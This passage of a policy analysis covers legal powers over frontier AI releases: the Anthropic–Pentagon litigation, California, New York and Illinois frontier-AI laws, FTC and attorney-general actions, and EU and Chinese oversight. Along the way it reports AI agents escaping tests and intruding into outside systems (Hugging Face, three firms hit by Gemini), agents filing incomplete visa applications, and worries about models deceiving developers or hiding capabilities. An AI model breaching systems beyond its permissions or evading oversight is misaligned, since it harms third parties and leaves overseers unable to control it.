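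The D.C. Circuit treated the missing FASCSA notice as a harmless error, according to Mondaq, and also rejected the constitutional claim. Five weeks earlier, the same court had been stricter in a case about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The judges in that case, as quoted by Lin, could not presume that a chance to respond would have made no difference. Anthropic had at least known for months that the Pentagon objected to its terms, but it had not seen the risk assessment.

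In California, Lin found that Anthropic had not established one of its constitutional claims, that the president had no power at all to tell every agency to stop using its products. The loss had little practical effect, because she also held that the Pentagon and eight other agencies had acted unlawfully when they carried out the orders.

### Contractors that use Claude

A designation affects companies that have no dispute with the government. After Hegseth's posts, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if fully enforced, would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

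Under the narrower restriction that survives, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not affect their other business or sales to the rest of the government. Even this restriction can be hard to obey, because Claude may be built into a tool that a contractor buys from someone else. The Pentagon has asked contractors to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products.

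Law firms differ on how cautious contractors should be. A Mondaq article says they have no duty to remove Claude or certify anything until a contracting officer directs them to in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* recommends treating the order as an active requirement now. Contractors that follow the second recommendation may drop Claude before anyone directs them to, which would extend the designation's effect beyond its legal terms.

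### Whether a buyer may insist

The Pentagon has a good case for choosing its own terms. A government that buys a tool does not normally let the seller decide which lawful missions to use it for. Voters can remove a president whose military decisions they dislike, but they cannot remove Anthropic's management. Michael also told the court that Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time to request an exception. If that is accurate, commanders had reason to worry about depending on the company's answer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, complains that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, also filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit.

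Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. If the Pentagon had let the contract end, Anthropic would have had few grounds to sue.

Hegseth went much further when he told every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. If the government only refuses to buy from a company, the company can still sell elsewhere on its own terms, but threatening its other customers penalises it for keeping a safety restriction at all. Other developers can see that penalty, and trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment.

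The FASCSA exclusion falls between these two. It resembles a buyer's choice because it covers only Pentagon work, but it also stops contractors from choosing Claude for that work and labels Anthropic a security risk. Accountability to voters is a weaker argument where surveillance is secret, since the public cannot object to a use it never hears about. Congress could settle the matter by limiting surveillance and autonomous weapons by law, because "all lawful uses" would then exclude whatever it prohibited.

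### OpenAI's agreement and the Pentagon's alternatives

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic staff that later leaked. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

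A single developer's refusal has limited effect if the Pentagon can buy a comparable model from a rival. Under the January clause, every AI supplier faces the same demand, and each knows that a competitor may accept it. But Anthropic gained bargaining power when it had a model that officials particularly wanted. In April, a few weeks after the designation, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using the model. Lin cited this as further evidence that the government did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

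### The position in December

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It complained that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). By early December the court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case.

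Until it does, the FASCSA exclusion stays in force and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic.

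## Disclosure duties, audits and complaints in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that regulate how a developer makes its release decisions but leave the decisions to the developer. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new model. If it breaks its own rules, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. The federal government had no comparable law in 2026. It relied on a consumer-protection inquiry and a voluntary accord, while the White House urged Congress to override the state laws.

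### California's SB 53

A 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener would have required safety tests of some models before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI and other large companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which does not require such tests, became law in September 2025.

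*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply only to large developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Their frameworks must address catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. To count, the incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

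A framework must describe how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators and reviews its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy". The company chooses the thresholds and decides which safeguards are adequate.

A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. The report can be an ordinary system card, and large developers must summarise their risk assessments in it. Because the report may appear on the day of release, outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand. Under the law, deployment includes publishing a model's weights, which the White House's unpublished review framework reportedly doesn't cover. A limited release to partners also seems to count as deployment, unless they receive the model mainly to develop or evaluate it.

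The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. Each fine would be at most 0.2% of the company's annual revenue, so embarrassment may matter more than the fine. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

A company can also change its framework. If the change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could therefore loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and explain the change a few weeks later.

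### The deployment bar New York removed

New York's original RAISE Act went further than SB 53. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", such as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version drops the prohibition, according to the law firm Cooley's analysis, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole original article and replaces it with one that has no such rule.

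The bar would have been hard to apply, because neither the developer nor the attorney general could have been sure in advance which risks a court would find unreasonable. But it would have covered a case that the current law allows, in which a developer faithfully follows its own weak framework and releases a dangerous model.

Lawmakers also dropped an annual audit and a section protecting whistleblowers, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

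The amended act sets one condition for release. Under section 1428, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but does not address the safety of a particular model. After a hearing, a developer that fails to file can face a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

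The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can write further rules and consider additional reporting requirements. California's law does not give the state's Office of Emergency Services similarly broad power.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law closely follows the other two laws' definitions and thresholds, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is the independent annual audit that New York had dropped. Large developers must hire the auditor themselves, and the audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

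The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and lets investors judge it. The auditor checks whether a developer follows its stated procedures, and Illinois does not decide which models are good or bad. The audit addresses a weakness in the Californian approach, where outsiders can rarely see whether a company ran the tests it promised. But an annual audit may come months after a release, and the auditor may find that a company fully followed a procedure that was itself inadequate.

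| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Closely follows the same thresholds |
| **What they must publish** | Safety framework and a report on each new model | The same; they must also file a statement on ownership and contacts | Safety framework, reports on new models and information on audit results |
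| **Outside audit** | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| **Deadline for reporting critical incidents** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | 72 hours as a rule |
| **Who enforces** | Attorney general | Attorney general; the regulator enforces the filing duty | Attorney general |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
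| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Can anyone stop a release?** | No | Not on safety grounds | No |

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) confirms that this was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds in all three of the company's hacking evaluations. OpenAI therefore applied the associated safeguards as a precaution.

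Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework required special protections to prevent models with High cyber capability from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these protections in place before release. The safeguards in the system card mainly addressed a different danger, that people might use the model for attacks.

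OpenAI replied that a model needed the extra protections only if it combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts.

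The critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

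OpenAI's reading may have been honest, but that would not necessarily be a defence. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would still have to decide what the framework required. OpenAI's case would have been stronger if it had amended the framework before the release, instead of explaining its interpretation in a document released with the model.

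The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December there was no public sign that it had penalised OpenAI over this release or cleared the company. The Midas Project could not sue under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty in court. The law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but this dispute was about compliance rather than an incident. Even if a case had succeeded, the 
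penalty would have been a fine, and GPT-5.3-Codex could have stayed on sale.

The dispute also gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises in their frameworks, especially because SB 53 does not set a minimum level of protection. A company might put its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary document. But vague wording has a drawback too, since customers and critics can see it.

### State complaints under older laws

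The Hugging Face intrusion in July exposed a gap in SB 53's disclosure rules, which did not cover it, according to The Next Web, citing Politico. The law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, which developers must report, only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

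In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Calvin welcomed the proposal because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers. California's legislative session was in its final days, and it is unclear whether lawmakers adopted the change.

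State attorneys general instead relied on general consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated such laws. They told it to preserve documents and not to punish whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop all internal evaluations that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely.

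That last request could have interfered unhelpfully with release decisions. OpenAI relied on such tests when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical a few weeks later. If the company had stopped them but still released the model, it would have known less about the danger. The attorneys general had a better case for demanding secure test environments.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September. He said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) that developers had to prevent cyberattacks both during testing and after release. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and notified affected organisations, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

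Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, which made the intrusion "entirely foreseeable". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. If the state proves its allegations, a court could order OpenAI to end the nuisance, which could in principle force the company to change how it tests models.

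Florida challenged a product's release more directly when it sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, alleging that they released ChatGPT despite knowing that it harmed users. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state relies on product liability, negligence and deceptive-practices law. Florida wants civil penalties and a court order that would, among other changes, stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent. Such a suit comes after the release, but a judge could still impose conditions on how the company offers the product.

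### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware had unusual leverage over OpenAI because the company had begun as a charity and a nonprofit still controlled its business. State attorneys general supervise how charities use their assets, so OpenAI needed both of them not to oppose its plan to restructure the business as a more conventional company.

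In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and Delaware Attorney General Kathleen Jennings warned OpenAI's board to improve safety. They argued that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" (MLex, 2025). The following month, they let OpenAI's recapitalization plan go ahead on conditions. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), these conditions were meant to ensure that charitable assets are used for their intended purpose, prioritize safety and keep OpenAI in California.

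Under these terms, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks and can halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' interests.

The committee therefore has more power over individual releases than any official does under the three state laws. However, its members belong to OpenAI's own governing structure, and the attorneys general did not reserve a right to make release decisions. The attorneys general can try to enforce the terms if OpenAI ignores them, but they would have difficulty challenging the committee if it reviewed a risky model and allowed its release. It is unclear whether the committee had any part in OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

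Other states cannot easily copy this arrangement, because it depended on OpenAI's charitable origins and on a corporate transaction for which the company needed the attorneys general to cooperate. An attorney general would not have this leverage over a developer that has always been an ordinary business.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

By early October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. *Investigaţie deschisă asupra OpenAI de procurorul general al Californiei*, a Romanian report from Observator News that relays Reuters, says the FTC was looking for dangers to consumers. Reuters called the investigation the first formal US enforcement action to examine AI agents that act outside the limits their developers set.

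The commission does not appear to have explained its legal basis publicly. The most likely one is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The commission can demand documents and testimony while it investigates. Section 6(b) of the act also lets it order companies to file special reports, even without suspecting a particular violation.

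If a developer advertised safeguards that it did not use, the FTC could bring a deception claim more easily than an unfairness claim. Deception claims would let the FTC enforce some published safety promises nationwide, much as California's attorney general can under SB 53. The FTC would have to show that the broken promise mattered to consumers, which may be difficult for a technical clause in a long framework. An unfairness claim would not require a broken promise, but the July intrusion mainly harmed another company, and OpenAI would dispute that its internal tests were likely to injure consumers.

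The FTC has no general power to approve AI models before release. If it proves a violation, it can order a company to stop the practice, and it can ask a federal court for an injunction. Settlements can also bar a company from using a technology. In 2023 the drugstore chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years after the FTC accused it of using the technology without reasonable safeguards. A similar settlement could restrict an AI product, but only after an investigation and probably long after the product's release.

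### The White House accord and its deadlines

Six companies signed the September accord: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, signed for it. According to CBS News, the text describes the accord as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles".

Under the dates agreed on 3 December, the companies are to have external auditors by 31 December and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. By the end of December, they are also to announce how they will introduce controls that keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). The wording is weakest for the board reviews, where the companies "will aim" to have an independent committee meet by the end of January.

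If the companies keep to this schedule, their auditors will start work a year before the Illinois requirement applies. But no regulator can fine a company for missing a date. Outsiders also learn little from the hiring of an auditor unless they know what the auditor may examine and whether anyone will publish the results. The accord might still have some legal effect, because the FTC could bring a deception claim against a company that falsely claims in public to meet its commitments.

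Clayton's Super Intelligence Force is preparing policy recommendations for the president and has 120 days to report. Counted from Trump's announcement on 4 October, the deadline is 1 February 2027, one day after the companies' January target.

Under its reported charter, the group will consider whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times. It will also study standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. Its vice chairs include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, whose agency is investigating some of the accord's signatories, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is a member.

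Clayton has suggested that he wants more than voluntary cooperation. In October he said Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat", and that a developer was responsible if its product hacked a website. MeriTalk (2026) reports that, to explain why the task force was considering mandatory incident reports, he cited Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. Officials told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and to prevent a repeat.

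Such a duty would give officials information that companies now share voluntarily, but it would not let officials stop a release. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Congressional backing matters because the president can direct federal agencies but generally needs a statute to impose new reporting duties on private companies.

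### Federal efforts to override the states

Federal law could preempt, or displace, the state disclosure duties before some of them take effect. Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI laws, and his administration later published a policy framework that called on Congress to preempt them. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the framework's targets include state laws that regulate "AI development", and describes New York's and California's frontier AI laws as likely to face a federal challenge.

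The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against another kind of state AI law, Colorado's statute on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and the frontier laws remain valid unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

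Developers have a reasonable argument for a single national rule. California gives a company 15 days to report a critical incident, while New York and Illinois normally give it 72 hours. More states could add their own audits and forms, which would take up staff time without necessarily making a model safer. But the three laws share a template, which keeps this problem small for now, and they mainly cover companies that earn more than $500 million a year.

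OpenAI supports what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that later become a national standard. It was less supportive of state laws earlier, and endorsed SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out in August that some companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. Bonta, who has opposed several federal attempts to preempt state AI laws, joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI developers. His positions are compatible because Congress can set a national minimum and let states go further.

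SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own, and New York can do the same. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A confidential testing agreement with the agency could therefore limit what the developer has to publish in California, even if Congress never passes a preemption law.

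None of the three laws lets a state block a frontier model, so preemption would not remove such a power. It would remove the legal duty to publish and follow a safety framework, unless Congress enacted a replacement. Critics of a release would then rely more on general consumer-protection law, if Congress left it intact, and would find it harder to prove that a company had broken its own rules.

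## Powers to block or withdraw a model in the European Union, China and the United Kingdom

The European Commission can order a developer to take a model off the European Union's market, but it does not approve models before release. In China, a company needs the authorities' approval before it opens a generative AI service to the public. British officials test frontier models only if the developer agrees, and they have no general power to stop a release.

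### Whom the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American companies. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, require corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

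Article 55 of the Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must test the model, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, but it does not need permission to release the model.

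### How a case starts

If a model on sale in Europe turns out to write working attack code after a simple jailbreak, the AI Office can look into it on its own initiative. *Article 89* of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets the office take "the necessary actions" to monitor developers. Two outside groups can also formally ask it to act.

The EU has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose tasks are listed on the European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel* page. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level (European Commission, *Article 90*). It must describe the facts and give its reasons, but it does not need to show that the developer broke a rule. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified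 alerts*, 2025), which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The Commission can then choose whether to use its powers, but it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The other group is downstream providers, companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model. They can complain that the developer has broken its duties under Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them to identify themselves, explain why they qualify and give reasons for the complaint, with evidence if possible. The page sets no deadline for a decision.

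In the example, a software company that uses the model in its product could complain through this channel, but being attacked with the model's code would not entitle a hospital to do so. The hospital could not use the public complaints form either, because the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55. Employees and others with a professional connection to the developer can report violations anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. Outside critics such as the Midas Project have no formal right to start a case, though they can try to persuade the panel or the AI Office.

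### Information requests and evaluations

The European Commission would probably begin by requesting information. *Article 91* lets it request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, even if it does not suspect a violation. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

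If the developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel, whether or not the developer's answers were sufficient. Before asking for access to the model, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.

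The European Commission adopted detailed rules for evaluations in July, and they have been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let the Commission demand access to a model's weights and source code and to the computers that host it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off logging so that it cannot watch what the testers do.

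This is much more than CAISI can demand in the United States, where access depends on agreements with developers. But testing a frontier model using its weights requires secure computers and rare skills. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports, citing the German news site Heise. Until they are ready, it will have to rely heavily on outside experts. The rules require it to check those experts' independence, including any contracts with developers in the previous 12 months.

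### Mitigation, withdrawal and recall

If the evaluation confirms the danger, the Commission has three kinds of measure under the European Commission's *Article 93*, all of which must be "necessary and appropriate":

- It can tell the developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the developer's representative in the EU.
- It can tell the developer to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk.
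- It can tell the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products customers already have. For a hosted model, either would probably mean cutting off European users. Even a recall order would not retrieve weights that users had already downloaded.

The article calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. In the example, the Commission might first ask for a better filter against attack code. The developer could offer such a filter during a structured dialogue. The Commission could then make that commitment binding and end the matter. The Commission could reopen formal proceedings if the developer broke the commitment, if the Commission had relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the risk changed significantly.

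Under Article 93, only the Commission's power to require mitigation depends on an evaluation and a serious concern. Read literally, the article would let the Commission withdraw a model without testing it, but would require testing before the Commission could demand a better filter. EU courts would probably not accept this reading in full, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. Without an evaluation, the Commission would struggle to prove that it needed to withdraw the model rather than require a filter.

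### Urgent measures

The July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests protected by the Act. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence so far suggests the developer has broken the Act.

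The Commission's power to take a model off the market before proceedings begin comes closer than any other part of the EU system to a power to block a release. But the regulation does not say how long an interim measure may last or expressly give the developer a hearing beforehand. A developer could also question the power's legal basis, because the AI Act authorised the Commission to adopt detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings on fines, and this power arguably goes beyond that. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only governs how it does so in an emergency. No court appears to have considered the question.

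### Fines and appeals

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act, failing to answer an information request properly, refusing access for an evaluation, and ignoring a measure under Article 93. The developer must also have acted intentionally or negligently, which Article 93 does not require for a withdrawal.

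Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the unredacted file. The Commission has five years from the end of the violation to impose a fine. Its investigative steps restart that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

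A developer facing withdrawal of its model also has procedural rights. A recital of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies the protections of EU product-safety law where the Act's own rules are not enough. Under those protections, authorities must explain a measure and normally give the developer at least ten working days to comment, but they can skip the comment period in an emergency.

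The Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. It can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and it can annul a withdrawal order if the order was unlawful. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend the decision, so the developer would have to ask the court to suspend it and show that the suspension was urgent. Even so, the developer would have a more dependable route to court than Anthropic had against the Commerce Department's order in June.

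### The Commission's first four months

The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* had appeared by 26 August, which supports the earlier date.

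Some requests concerned security, tests by outside experts and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. More than 30 companies received another set of questions because they had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks on compliance.

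The requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies may ignore a simple request for some AI systems. But general-purpose models fall under Article 91, which says that developers "shall supply" the information. Article 101 provides fines for those that do not, so it would be risky for a developer to rely on the title.

The Commission spoke more sharply after further reports of agents escaping from tests. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

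On 6 November the AI Office sent more detailed questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and which models were involved. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), which cites the news outlet Rapporteur, the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

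Several reports, including Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), described the Commission as investigating the two companies. Virkkunen distinguished investigations from information requests in November, telling journalists that requests always come first and that investigations were also possible. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had evaluated a model under Article 92, accepted binding commitments or ordered a withdrawal.

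In an open letter, The Future Society and other groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to move faster and follow the information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also wanted the EU to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models. This second proposal may be more urgent, since the Commission can hardly tell which model needs an evaluation if it learns about incidents from newspapers.

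### Models that have not reached the market

The Hugging Face intrusion raises a harder legal question because it happened during a test, and Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers such incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) had reported similar doubts among legal experts a month earlier. By then Google had also disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

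A Commission official answered that the Commission would not apply the rules to the testing itself, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the official, this broad reading will probably cause legal disputes. The Act's exclusion for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which gives the Commission an argument. OpenAI could reply that it never meant to test anything in the real world, and that an accident does not put a model on the market.

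The Commission would have a better case if a model involved in an incident were already on sale in Europe. OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.6 only days before a version of it was involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. The Commission could treat the intrusion as evidence about the commercial model's risks, but OpenAI would point out that its test version lacked the commercial version's safeguards.

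OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to reduce risks and report incidents. The Commission must take such commitments into account when it sets a fine. The Commission can ask questions and apply pressure over an unreleased model such as GPT-6.1 Astra, but it cannot use its power to withdraw a product until the model is released.

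### China's approval before public service

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that produce text, images, sound or video for the public in China. A company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes ordinary chatbots.

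The procedure works much like licensing, though Chinese officials call it a filing. The company submits its assessment, test questions, keyword filters and information about its training data to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Provincial officials check the material and can test the service before they pass the application to the national office. The company waits for approval before it opens the service to the public.

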